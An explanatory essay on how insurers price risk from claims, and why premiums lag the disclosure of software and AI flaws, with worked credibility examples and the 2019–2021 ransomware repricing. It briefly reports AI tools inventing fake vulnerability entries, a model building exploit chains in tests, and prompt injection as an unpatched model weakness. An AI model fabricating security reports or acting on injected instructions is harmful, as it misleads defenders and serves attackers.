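# Loss-based risk pricing, disclosed vulnerabilities and the incentive to make AI systems safer

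## How insurance prices risk, and what a disclosed flaw is

Insurers price most business insurance from claims they have already paid. Weaknesses in software and AI systems often become public long before they lead to a claim, and most never lead to one. A firm's premium can therefore stay the same for some time after a weakness becomes known. This delay matters for safety because a higher premium could give the firm another reason to fix the weakness before it causes a loss.

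Suppose a distribution company runs a file-transfer server open to the internet. In March, the maker of the server's software announces a serious flaw that lets outsiders read the files without a password. As far as the company can tell, nobody has done so. Its cyber insurance, which covers the costs of break-ins, comes up for renewal in April. The company's risk has gone up, at least until it installs a fix, but its claims record has not changed. The renewal price will reflect the higher risk only if the insurer's pricing method uses more than the claims record.

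### What goes into a premium

Unlike most sellers, an insurer sets its price before it knows what the product will cost, so every part of the price is a forecast. In *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, Werner and Modlin (2016) write the premium as the sum of expected losses, the cost of handling claims, other expenses such as brokers' commission and taxes, and profit. They stress that a rate is "an estimate of the expected value of future costs", and that past claims are used only as evidence about those costs. This principle allows an insurer to charge for a flaw that has not yet caused any loss, although the insurer may lack the evidence to estimate what the flaw will cost.

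The expected loss per insured unit is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. In Werner and Modlin's example, 2 million insured units produce 100,000 claims averaging $3,000 each, which comes to $150 a unit. The insurer charges $200 a unit, and the remaining $50 has to cover expenses and profit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that in an ordinary year the distribution company has a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost its insurer $2 million. Expected claims are then $20,000. With $9,000 for expenses and $6,000 for profit and uncertainty, the premium is $35,000. If the flaw, left open all year, raises the chance to 1.5%, expected claims rise to $30,000 and the old premium no longer covers claims and expenses. If the company closes the flaw after a month, the extra expected cost is only about $830, too little to justify much of an underwriter's time.

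Werner and Modlin's sum includes the charge for uncertainty in profit. An insurer must hold capital in case premiums fall short, and those who supply it expect a return. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that more volatile losses require a larger capital buffer. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, surveys other methods that build uncertainty into the premium formula directly. Either way, two firms with the same expected claims can face different prices, and a flaw that nobody knows how to assess could raise a premium even if the insurer's best estimate of claims hardly changes.

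Insurers usually check whether prices were adequate by calculating the loss ratio, which is the claims incurred in a period as a percentage of the premiums earned. Werner and Modlin's insurer, which pays out $150 of every $200 in premiums, has a loss ratio of 75%. US cyber insurance had a loss ratio of 53% in 2025, according to a report by the insurance rating agency AM Best, summarised in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). A firm with no claims has a loss ratio of zero, even if its systems have flaws.

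At renewal, an insurer can change the retention, the policy limit and the exclusions as well as the price. The retention is the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself. With a retention of $100,000, the distribution company pays the first $100,000 of the loss from any break-in. Werner and Modlin note that a $500 deductible (one form of retention) mostly spares the insurer from handling trivial claims, while a $1 million deductible leaves the policyholder with real risk. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, so with a $5 million limit the company pays the last $3 million of an $8 million loss. A limit can apply to a single loss or to all losses in a policy period, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the cover. If the policy excludes physical damage,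 the insurer pays for stolen data but not for warehouse machinery that the intruders wreck. An insurer worried about a flaw might respond by tightening any of these terms and leaving the premium unchanged.

Insurers have two broad ways to fit a price to a particular firm. One, experience rating, uses the past claims of the firm or its group, usually over two to five years. In one of Werner and Modlin's worked cases, a business whose claims over three years ran above expectation pays 10.7% more. The increase is smaller than the excess in claims because the insurer gives past claims only partial weight, called credibility, against its prior estimate. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2021), a professional body for actuaries, explains that one unusual year is a poor guide to a firm's underlying risk, and that a good system should not let it cause large swings in the firm's costs.

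Exposure rating uses features that an insurer can observe without waiting for a claim, such as size, sector or security controls. An insurer might charge a hospital more than a bakery with the same turnover, and charge either of them less if staff need a second proof of identity to log in. Werner and Modlin describe a version called schedule rating, in which an underwriter adds or subtracts a percentage for things that past claims do not yet reflect. For example, if a firm has just started a loss-control programme, the underwriter expects fewer claims than its record would suggest and can lower the price immediately. In their sample worksheet for workplace injuries, the quality of a firm's safety organisation can raise or lower the premium by up to 15%, and all such adjustments together are capped at 25%. They warn against counting the programme twice, since its effects will eventually appear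 in the claims as well.

So insurers already have a way to price an open flaw. An underwriter could add a surcharge for the unpatched server in much the same way. The distribution company's premium would not change in April if it were based on claims experience alone, but it might if the insurer also priced observable features, inspected the server and had some basis for turning what it found into a percentage.

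### From report to patch

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software or an AI system that someone could use to cause harm, or that could cause harm by itself. A flaw is disclosed once somebody publishes it or reports it to people who could act on it. It is exploited once attackers are known to have used it against real targets. Disclosure can come before or after exploitation, and either can happen without the other.

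Ordinary software has an established process for recording flaws. The person who finds a flaw, often an outside researcher, requests an identifier under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), a public list that dates from 1999. The non-profit MITRE maintains the list with US government sponsorship. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards agency NIST, the request is considered by MITRE or one of many authorised organisations, including software vendors. That organisation can reject the request or reserve an identifier while details are still missing. A vendor that thinks the flaw is not real can have the entry marked as disputed. Published entries usually reach NIST's National Vulnerability Database within an hour.

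NIST's staff then add detail to some of them: the type of weakness, the affected products and, if nobody has yet supplied one, a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. NIST now does this only for flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited and for flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. For other flaws, users of the database depend on what the original reporter or vendor supplied.

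The score rates how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow. It does not measure how likely an attack is, or whether a given firm has the affected software facing the internet. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore argues that security teams need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact before they decide what to repair first. A score also does not prove that a flaw exists. The security company JFrog examined 55 entries from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. The invented entries had still reached the official database, and one had a score of 10. An insurer that added a fixed surcharge for every high score would have charged for a flaw that did not exist.

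Assigning a number to a flaw does not fix it. The software's maker has to write a patch, and each customer then has to install it, which can mean testing it first and taking a system out of service. Until a customer installs the patch, it remains open to attack through a publicly known flaw. Releasing a patch can even increase the risk for firms that are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was fixed. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's threat researchers think attackers increasingly use AI for this.

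Most disclosed flaws are never known to be exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that became known as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same months. This percentage compares two counts from the same period. It is not the chance that a given flaw will be exploited, since attacks can begin years after publication. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of data, but the findings do little to promote it, since early exploitation stayed roughly level while disclosures rose sharply. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

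In Garrity's data, the minority of flaws that were exploited had a median time of 80 days from publication to known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of them, attacks had begun by the day of publication. CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days in the most dangerous cases. Insurance policies commonly run for a year, so a flaw can be published and exploited within a single policy term.

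Software built around AI models goes through the same process, and Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in such products in the first half of 2026. Flaws in the models themselves often get no CVE number, because the CVE Program's *Researcher Reservation Guidelines* describe a vulnerability in terms of exploitable code that requires a change to the code or specification. One such flaw is a weakness to prompt injection, in which text planted in material a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. These flaws often have no patch either, because the weakness lies in what the model has learned, and retraining may make failures rarer without eliminating them.

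### Moral hazard, and premiums that follow care

Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to patch. Moral hazard means that an insured firm takes less care because the insurer bears part of the loss. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, explain that the insured party pays the whole cost of being careful but receives only some of the benefit, so it takes too little care.

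Insurance priced without regard to a flaw can remove most of a company's financial reason to fix it. Suppose a break-in would cost the distribution company $2.1 million, of which its retention is $100,000, and installing the patch would cost $6,000 in staff time and lost business. Leaving the flaw open for the year adds half a percentage point to the chance of a break-in, or $10,500 in expected losses. Without insurance, the company would patch. With insurance at a price that ignores the flaw, its own share of the expected losses is only $500, so patching would cost more than it saves. If the insurer charges $10,000 more for an unpatched server, patching is worthwhile again. Real firms also take care because customers may leave and managers may lose their jobs after a breach, so insurance rarely weakens the incentive this much.

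In Parra and Winter's account, moral hazard arises because a contract cannot specify every precaution in advance. A motor policy, for example, does not prescribe how closely the driver watches the road. An insurer's options depend heavily on whether it can observe the policyholder's care, so Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed the two cases separately. When the insurer cannot observe care, the standard remedy is a retention, which leaves some of the loss with the policyholder. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the further tools available to an insurer that can observe care: premiums matched to the individual risk, monitoring, and cover that depends on the firm meeting set standards. Trout works for a company that deals in AI insurance, but the list is conventional.

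Premiums that respond only to claims are a weak incentive to prevent rare losses. Parra and Winter show that the prospect of cheaper cover next year can restore some effort, but only if the insurer is unsure how risky the firm is. A year without an accident then makes the firm look safer, and its premium falls. When losses are rare, however, a clean year is weak evidence of safety. With the figures above, a firm that patches has a 99% chance of a clean year and one that ignores the flaw has a 98.5% chance, so their records will almost always be identical. A premium that depended on whether the firm had patched would distinguish them at the next renewal.

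Many premiums track neither. Trout observes that an insurer that sets prices only by company size, sector and scale of deployment gives up one of its main ways to reward precaution, although the premium still rises as a firm does more of the risky activity. Trout also reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan their policyholders' systems continuously for flaws, where they once relied on an annual questionnaire. Scanning removes one obstacle to pricing a disclosed flaw, because the insurer can now see an unpatched server, but it still has to decide how much that flaw should change the premium.

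Three questions follow for cyber insurance and for the newer cover against AI failures. The first is the length of the pricing lag, meaning the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the resulting change in insurance prices or terms. The second is whether that lag is a mistake. Few published flaws are ever known to be exploited, and some are not real, so an insurer that waits may be judging weak evidence correctly. The third is whether the lag leads firms to fix less than they otherwise would, which could be true even if every insurer behaves sensibly.

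## How a price built on past claims responds to a new flaw

The pricing lag consists of several shorter delays. After a flaw becomes public, someone has to build a working exploit, a method that reliably uses the flaw to gain access. An attacker then has to break into an insured firm, and the firm has to discover the intrusion and make a claim. The insurer settles the claim, pools it with others, revises its rates, and charges each firm the new rate when its policy next renews. These delays range from hours to years, and they can overlap, since an insurer may revise its estimates before it settles a claim.

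### From disclosure to a claim

The time needed to build an exploit depends mostly on the defences around the flaw. Coalition, an insurer that also sells security tools, writes in its post *After Mythos* that finding flaws was never the scarce skill. Modern systems shuffle the memory addresses of their code and confine browsers to a restricted space, so an attacker may have to combine three or four flaws, which used to take specialists weeks or months. Coalition expects AI to shorten this work, citing tests from April 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos model built such combinations itself.

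Measurements of this delay disagree widely. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports an estimate by Google's Mandiant investigators that attacks began on average seven days before the patch came out. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5 days, down from 8.5, between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws. The mean was 28.5 days, so a minority of flaws took far longer. VulnCheck's median, mentioned earlier, was 80 days. The figures probably differ because the companies count different flaws. Rapid7 concentrates on new ones with high severity scores and leaves out old ones that attackers took up late.

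Claims may not follow soon after the first attacks. Hinton (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* that attackers tried to use two flaws in the web language PHP four days before the patches appeared in October 2026, but Coalition expected claims to follow only weeks later.

Whether an exploit reaches a particular firm depends on how soon the firm patches and whether attackers expect the return to justify the work. The median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of its known exploited flaws, according to figures Hinton cites. Coalition expects mid-sized manufacturers and regional hospitals to be at risk as exploits take less work to develop, because until now attacking them has seldom justified weeks of skilled work.

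Spies try to stay hidden, so their intrusions often take longer to detect than ransomware, which is revealed by the ransom demand. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time from intrusion to detection was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Kutscher describes intruders with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM who stayed for nearly 400 days. Firms commonly keep system logs for only 90 days, so by the time such an intrusion is detected, nobody may be able to tell how the intruder got in. The insurer would then receive a claim that it could not connect to any particular flaw.

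Reporting adds more delay. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) analysed the notices that firms sent to attorneys general in eight US states about breaches between 2012 and 2021. The share of breaches reported within the quarter in which they occurred fell from over 30% in 2017 to under 15% in 2021. Larger breaches took longer to report. In some periods, a late burst of notices four or five quarters after the breaches made up as much as 25% of the total.

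Most of these states do not publish the date of discovery, so the data cannot show whether firms became slower to notice breaches or slower to report them. A firm may also call its insurer well before it notifies a regulator, since the insurer may be paying for the investigators. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) puts some reporting delays at five to ten years. Some of those firms did not realise they had been attacked or could not work out what the thieves had taken, and others kept quiet to protect their reputation.

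Slower reporting can hide a rise in risk. The chain-ladder method, a common way to estimate the final number of claims, assumes that claims arrive at the same pace as in earlier years. Suppose 30% of breaches used to be reported in the first quarter. An insurer that hears of 30 breaches will then project 100. If the share has since dropped to 15%, 200 breaches also produce 30 early reports, and the insurer still projects 100 even though the number of breaches has doubled. Avanzi and colleagues advise against the basic version of this method and warn insurers not to treat a low number of early reports as good news.

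### From a claim to a new price

An insurer adds a claim to its figures as soon as it hears of it, by setting aside an estimate of the cost. That estimate can stay uncertain for years. *Cyber loss modeling needs update as ransomware trends fragment* (Araullo, 2025) explains that data breaches dominated cyber claims until 2018, and that lawsuits from the people affected gave those claims what insurers call a long tail. In 2021, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re suggested that the shift to ransomware would make claims reach their final cost sooner. Gallagher Re's *Are Cyber Development Patterns Changing Again* reopened the question with claims data covering more than $3 billion of premium, partly because many ransomware gangs had begun to steal data as well as encrypt it.

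Munich Re's *Cyber Knowledge Series 2024* is sceptical that the tail has shortened, because privacy lawsuits can bring large costs years after a policy began. Third-party claims are also rising by about 30%, according to the AM Best analysis in Insurance Journal. But Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* finds that lawyers often file class actions within days of a breach, which gives the insurer earlier warning, although the final cost may take years to settle.

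Insurers need many claims to estimate a claim rate, because a single claim is weak evidence. US insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims for 2025 on 5.84 million policies in force (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). That is about one claim for every hundred policies, though most of the policies are small additions to other business cover. At that rate, an insurer with 1,000 policies sees about ten claims a year from all causes. It can learn more from market-wide data, but those data arrive late. AM Best published its analysis of 2025 in June 2026, and Hinton's summary of the state regulators' figures followed in October.

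CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, gives an example of this delay in *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026). It saw claims rise during 2019, after the disclosure of a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep and the spread of ransomware that criminals could rent. Insurers collectively assessed the increase only when the 2019 accounts came out in early 2020.

Regulators can also slow rate changes, but this probably matters less in cyber insurance. Ordinary licensed insurers generally have to file their rates with US state regulators. Surplus lines insurers, which specialise in risks that the ordinary market avoids, mostly do not, and they wrote 72% of US cyber premium in 2025. However, surplus lines insurers may have to wait longer for complete claims data. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* infers from the gap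 between paid and incurred losses that their claims take longer to settle.

The last delay comes from the length of the policy. If annual policies renew evenly through the year, a new rate reaches customers after six months on average and takes a year to reach all of them.

Suppose the flaw in the distribution company's file-transfer server became public in March 2026, and attackers used it against other firms that summer. An insurer that relied on its own claims might revise its rates in January 2027. The company would then pay more from its renewal in April 2027, 13 months after disclosure. If the insurer waited for a market-wide report on 2026 that came out in October 2027, the company's price might not change until April 2028, 25 months after disclosure. By then the company would very likely have patched the server.

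### How much weight new claims get

Once the claims arrive, a standard formula sets how much they move the insurer's prior estimate:

price estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate, where Z = n/(n + k)

Z is the credibility of the new data, and n is the amount of it, measured here in policy-years (one policy in force for one year). The constant k is the amount of data at which the observed rate and the prior get equal weight. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines k as the year-to-year variance in claims due to chance alone, divided by the variance in true risk between the firms or groups the insurer is comparing. So k is large and prices move slowly when claims are mostly luck, but when firms differ a lot in true risk, k is small and the insurer should give each record more weight. Actuaries can estimate k from data, but they sometimes choose it by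 judgment.

An insurer might have a prior based on 400 claims in 40,000 policy-years, a rate of 1%, and sell 10,000 policies a year. A new flaw then doubles the true rate to 2%, so claims rise from about 100 a year to about 200. If the insurer counts every policy-year equally, k is 40,000. After one year Z is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.2%. The estimate reaches 1.43% after three years and 1.56% after five, and would take 36 years to reach 1.9%. If the insurer resets its prices once a year on this basis, its premiums over the first five years allow for about 646 of the 1,000 claims.

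Equal weighting makes sense only if a policyholder's underlying risk is stable over time. The textbook formula assumes this, but a new flaw changes the risk. Boor (2021) observes that real data often violate the stability assumption behind a common credibility rule, and gives ways to estimate the constants that alternative rules need. One simple alternative gives a fixed weight to the latest year and the remaining weight to the previous estimate. The table shows the average result for the same doubling of risk. Its last column shows how much the estimate would typically vary by chance, in percentage points, if an insurer had only 1,000 policies and the true rate stayed at 1%.

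| Weight on the latest year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Chance variation with 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every policy-year | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.56% | 0.11 after five years, then falling |
| 20% | 1.20% | 1.49% | 1.67% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1.50% | 1.88% | 1.97% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 0.32 |

An insurer that priced entirely on last year's claims would respond to the flaw at once. But with 1,000 policies, its estimate would also move by about a third in a year when the risk hadn't changed. The sensible amount of lag therefore depends on the insurer's size and how fast the risk changes. If the true claim rate moves up or down by about 0.05 percentage points a year, the most accurate fixed weight on the latest year is roughly 39% for an insurer with 10,000 policies and 15% for one with 1,000, so a small insurer that reacts slowly may be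 using its data well.

In practice an actuary would abandon the equal-weight formula before five years had passed, because a jump from 100 to 200 claims would be obvious. With 10,000 policies and a 1% claim rate, chance moves the yearly count by only about 10 in either direction. A flaw that affects only some customers is much harder to see. If it doubles the risk of 200 of the 10,000 firms, expected claims rise from 100 to 102, a change that no weighting of past years would reveal. This may be how individual flaws can go unpriced even though Trout judges that insurers seem to have priced cyber risk reasonably well in aggregate.

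When the portfolio's rate goes up, every customer pays the increase, including those who patched on the first day. To charge customers different rates, the insurer needs information about each one, and the most obvious source is the customer's own claims record.

### What one firm's record can earn

*A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities* applies the same formula to a single insured firm, where n is the number of years of data on that firm. If k is 100 and the average risk is 1% a year, then after ten years without a claim, Z is 10/110, or 0.09. The observed rate is zero, so the estimate falls to 0.91% and the firm gets a 9% discount on the part of its premium that pays for claims.

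This choice of k is fairly generous to the firm. When claims are this rare, the chance variance of one firm's yearly count is about 0.01. A k of 100 then implies that true risk varies between firms with a variance of 0.0001, or a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is about as large as the average risk. If the standard deviation were half a point, k would be 400 and ten years without a claim would earn a discount of only 2.4%.

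A firm with a 1% annual risk of a claim has a 90% chance of going ten years without one and earning the 9% discount. Halving that risk raises the chance to 95%. Most firms that did nothing will therefore pay the same price as a firm that paid for the fix.

Surcharges make the incentive somewhat stronger. One claim in the ten years would raise the estimate to 1.82%, twice the rate for a clean record. Averaged over discounts and surcharges, the share of any change in risk that reaches the price is Z. The distribution company's expected claims were $20,000 a year before the flaw appeared. If it halved its ordinary risk, its insurer would save $10,000 a year, and after ten years at the lower risk the company's premium would be about $900 a year lower on average. Experience rating usually looks back only two to five years, so the actual saving would be smaller. With five years of data it would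 be under $500 a year, and a $6,000 security measure would never pay for itself through lower premiums.

### What an absence of claims shows

Many disclosed flaws, and nearly all flaws in AI models, have no recorded claims. How much an insurer can infer from this depends on how many claims it should have seen if the risk were real.

If each policy-year carries the same independent chance p of a claim, the chance of no claims in n policy-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a conventional upper bound on p, the highest risk that is still reasonably plausible after a clean record. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean policy-years suggest a risk below about 1%. A portfolio of 300 firms can reach that total in one year, but a single firm would need 300 years. For a firm with ten clean years the exact bound is 26%, so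 its record doesn't rule out a risk of one claim every four years.

The 26% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the risk. The risk for the firm with ten clean years is probably far below it, but the insurer infers this from what it already knows about similar firms. For a new kind of AI system, the insurer may have no similar firms to compare, and the price then depends almost entirely on judgment.

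For a newly disclosed flaw, n should count only firms that run the affected software and the time since attackers could have known about it. If 200 customers run the software and three months pass without a claim, the insurer has 50 policy-years of evidence and an upper bound of about 6% a year. If only 15% of breaches are discovered within that time, the bound rises to about 40%. A bound that loose doesn't justify ignoring the flaw, but it also isn't evidence that anyone has attacked.

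Ten thousand policy-years without a claim lower the bound to 0.03%. With losses of $2 million each, the expected cost could still be as much as $600 a policy, which an insurer might absorb. With losses of $100 million each, it could be $30,000. A long period without claims can therefore rule out frequent losses but is of little help in pricing cover against very large ones.

The calculation also assumes that firms suffer losses independently. If 10,000 firms rely on one AI model and a single failure would hit them all, a year without that failure is closer to one observation than to 10,000. Insurers assess this sort of risk with catastrophe models, which simulate losses from their causes.

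Older data have a further weakness in cyber insurance because criminals look for another way in once a defence becomes common, whereas fires do not adapt to sprinklers. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while phishing by telephone rose to 11%. Ransomware gangs now destroy backups as well as encrypting files, so an insurer that based its discount for good backups on earlier claims may be discounting too much. Old claims can also lead insurers to overestimate risk, since some came through flaws that hardly anyone still has.

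Trout adds that late claims break the link between a firm's conduct and its premium. The firm may have changed its systems or closed down before the claims arrive, in which case a retention no longer gives anyone a reason to take care. Trout writes that insurers in a new market often prefer to sell small amounts of cover and use the resulting losses to work out the price. Some may underprice cover to collect data faster than their competitors.

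### Pricing the flaw directly

Disclosure gives an insurer a date on which the risk changed and a list of affected products, neither of which is in claims data. An insurer that uses exposure rating could add a surcharge for those products at the next renewal, before anyone has made a claim.

For this to work, the insurer has to know which customers have the flaw. Continuous scanning helps. Coalition, which scans its policyholders, says it contacts affected customers on the day it judges a new flaw to be serious. But a scan from outside will miss many flaws deep inside a firm's network, and it reveals little about how an AI model behaves.

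The insurer then has to decide how large the surcharge should be, and claims are a poor guide for a single flaw. If unpatched firms have a 2% annual risk of a claim and other firms have 1%, 200 unpatched firms will produce about four claims a year instead of two. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The insurer would need about 1,000 policy-years (20 claims against 10) before the pattern was reasonably clear. With 200 customers affected, collecting that much data would take five years, and most of them will have patched the flaw within months.

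So an insurer that requires claims evidence for each surcharge brings back the whole lag. It can avoid this by using other evidence, such as expert judgment or data on attacks, if its managers will trust it. It can also rate something more lasting than one flaw, such as how quickly a firm usually patches, because claims from many flaws then count towards the same estimate. A commentary in Security Magazine argues that underwriters should care less about lists of patched flaws than about defences that work against unknown ones, such as dividing a network so that an intruder cannot move through it freely.

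Timing limits what even a well-founded surcharge can do. Coalition reports that it uses a loss in one part of its business to refine its pricing elsewhere within days, but a one-year policy it has already sold normally keeps its price until renewal. A firm that leaves a server open for ten months and patches it the week before its renewal scan looks the same in that scan as a firm that patched immediately. The slower firm may still be riskier, because an intruder could have entered its network before the patch and stayed there. Many cyber policies cover breaches discovered during the policy term even if the break-in happened earlier. Avanzi and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers consider a firm's past security as well as its present security, and charge a firm that adopted a second login check last month more than one that did so a year ago.

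## What cyber insurance prices did as losses and flaws changed

Ransomware losses rose sharply between 2019 and 2021, and cyber insurers eventually more than doubled their prices. In 2026 the number of published flaws more than doubled, while prices kept falling in most of the world. These two episodes give a rough measure of the pricing lag for the market as a whole, but much less information about individual firms.

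### Prices before there were many claims

Cyber insurers started with almost no claims history. Steve Haase led the creation of an early policy for internet risks, which AIG underwrote in 1997. According to a book summary by getAbstract, premiums started at $2,500 a year, with 25% off for firms that held a security certificate. Haase had hardly any data showing that certified firms were safer, so the discount was sensible but largely a guess.

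Breach-notification laws later gave insurers a more predictable loss to cover. From 2003, California required firms to tell people whose personal data had been stolen, and by 2018 every US state had a similar law. After a breach, a firm had to pay for letters, lawyers and often credit monitoring. The cost depended heavily on how many people's records the firm held, which an underwriter could roughly estimate from the firm's revenue and sector.

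The best evidence on how insurers turned such facts into prices comes from the policy wording, application questionnaires and premium formulas that licensed insurers must file with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The researchers sorted the contents of each document into categories and identified 34 distinct questionnaires and 69 distinct rate schedules.

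Together, the questionnaires covered 118 topics, and the median questionnaire had 26 questions. Almost every insurer asked about past incidents, and most asked about measures such as firewalls and encryption, but few asked much about the systems a firm ran. One insurer asked how often the applicant scanned its network for flaws, but the questions that Romanosky and colleagues quote are about general practices rather than particular flaws.

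Of the 69 rate schedules, 19 used a flat rate and 50 adjusted a base rate for things like size, sector and claims history. Thirty-nine of those 50 also adjusted for answers about security. In slides on the same work, Romanosky and colleagues give an example of a flat rate for small businesses. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It set aside 35% of the premium for expenses and profit and charged everyone $153.

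Another schedule in the slides started from a firm's assets. A firm with $150 million in assets would pay $7,000 for $1 million of cover, or about $20,900 for $5 million. One list of sector multipliers ran from 0.85 for accountants to 1.20 for healthcare. A California insurer also asked whether the applicant had a written security policy and reviewed it every year. It multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were good, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if neither was. A $20,900 premium could therefore fall to about $16,700 or rise to about $25,100, a difference a finance director would notice. But a firm could have an excellent written policy and still leave its file-transfer server unpatched.

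In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator where their rates came from. Some used industry surveys. One had no claims in three years to base its rates on, and another took its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans. Several studied their competitors' rates. Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that this was common and appropriate, and for a new insurer it may well be better than guessing. But relying on competitors' rates can spread one insurer's mistake across a whole market, and a newly discovered risk may not affect prices until an insurer is willing to charge more than its rivals.

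These schedules probably understate how much judgment went into prices, since underwriters could often adjust the result. They also exclude surplus lines insurers, which mostly don't file rates. Still, at least 39 of the 69 schedules included security in the formula several years before ransomware became the main source of losses, though the questions were broad and the percentages were based on little data.

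### The ransomware repricing

Public warnings about ransomware came well before the price rises. The FBI warned in 2016 that attacks were increasing. In October 2019 it issued a notice about high-impact attacks on businesses, hospitals and local governments, and advised them to keep backups disconnected from their networks. By then, insurers could see the increase in their own claims. New York's insurance regulator later found in a survey of insurers that ransomware claims had risen 180% between early 2018 and late 2019.

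The US loss ratio for cyber insurance was about 45% in 2019, according to AM Best. It jumped to about 68% in 2020, stayed near 65% in 2021 and fell to about 43% in 2022.

Prices rose later. The insurance broker Marsh publishes an index of what its clients pay at renewal compared with a year earlier. It showed US cyber prices up 17% in the last quarter of 2020, then 35%, 56%, 96% and 130% in the four quarters of 2021. Total premiums outside surplus lines more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, to $4.6 billion, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023), though some of that growth came from new customers.

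The first double-digit price increase came a little over a year after the FBI's notice of October 2019, and the largest came more than two years after it. The first came over four years after the 2016 warning, but that delay is less clearly a mistake, since losses stayed moderate for most of that time. The delay after the 2019 notice is harder to defend, because by late 2019 insurers had both a specific public warning and a rise in their own claims.

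Insurers may have waited to raise prices because the business was still profitable. If expenses take 30% of premiums (an assumed figure), a loss ratio of 45% leaves the insurer with 25 cents of each premium dollar before investment income. A loss ratio of 68% leaves 2 cents. An insurer that raised prices in 2019 would have risked losing customers to competitors that were still earning good margins. By the end of 2020 those margins had mostly gone, and many insurers could raise prices at the same time.

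Prices were also slow to fall. The loss ratio fell in 2022, partly because insurers were now collecting higher premiums, but Marsh's index still showed a 28% price increase in the last quarter of that year. S&P Global (2025), citing the same index, reports that prices began to fall only in the third quarter of 2023. A firm that improved its security during 2021 could have waited two years for market prices to fall.

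Insurers also changed who could buy cover and on what terms. During 2021, many began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. They also looked for offline backups and for software that detects intruders on staff computers. Firms without these controls could get a smaller limit or a larger retention, or be refused cover. Multi-factor authentication had been one of the less common questions in Romanosky and colleagues' sample.

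These demands came well over a year after the FBI had advised offline backups, so insurers were late here too. But once ransomware losses had convinced them that the general risk was serious, they relied on security experts and investigators to decide which defences to demand, without waiting for enough claims to estimate the value of each control separately. A firm that faces refusal also has a much stronger reason to act than one offered a small discount. But a minimum requirement gives a firm no reason to go beyond it, and it doesn't address flaws that appear after the firm fills in the form.

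### More flaws and lower prices

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Most published flaws are never known to be exploited, and many of the new ones were already in old software before AI tools found them, so the risk of a break-in did not necessarily double.

Prices were falling as the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose. According to Hinton's account of the NAIC's annual report, US prices fell for eight straight quarters up to the first quarter of 2026, while the loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. The NAIC's staff describe this as "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", when insurers raised prices and restricted cover. They list faster attacks and dependence on shared suppliers among the trends that prices do not yet reflect.

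A loss ratio can rise because claims rise or because premiums fall. With claims unchanged, a 3% fall in prices would have raised the ratio from 48.7% to 50.2%, and a fall of about 8% would have raised it to 53%. Marsh's US index showed drops of 1% and 3% in the last two quarters of 2025, so price cuts probably explain only part of the increase.

The claims data are mixed. US insurers reported 20% more cyber claims in 2025, but policies in force rose by 33%, so claims per hundred policies fell from about 1.07 to 0.96. Most of the new policies were small additions to other business cover, which may produce fewer claims. In Chubb's data, claims from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue fell from 15 to 10 per hundred policies, but the average cost of a claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the expected cost per policy rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. For small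 and midsize companies, the average cost of a claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

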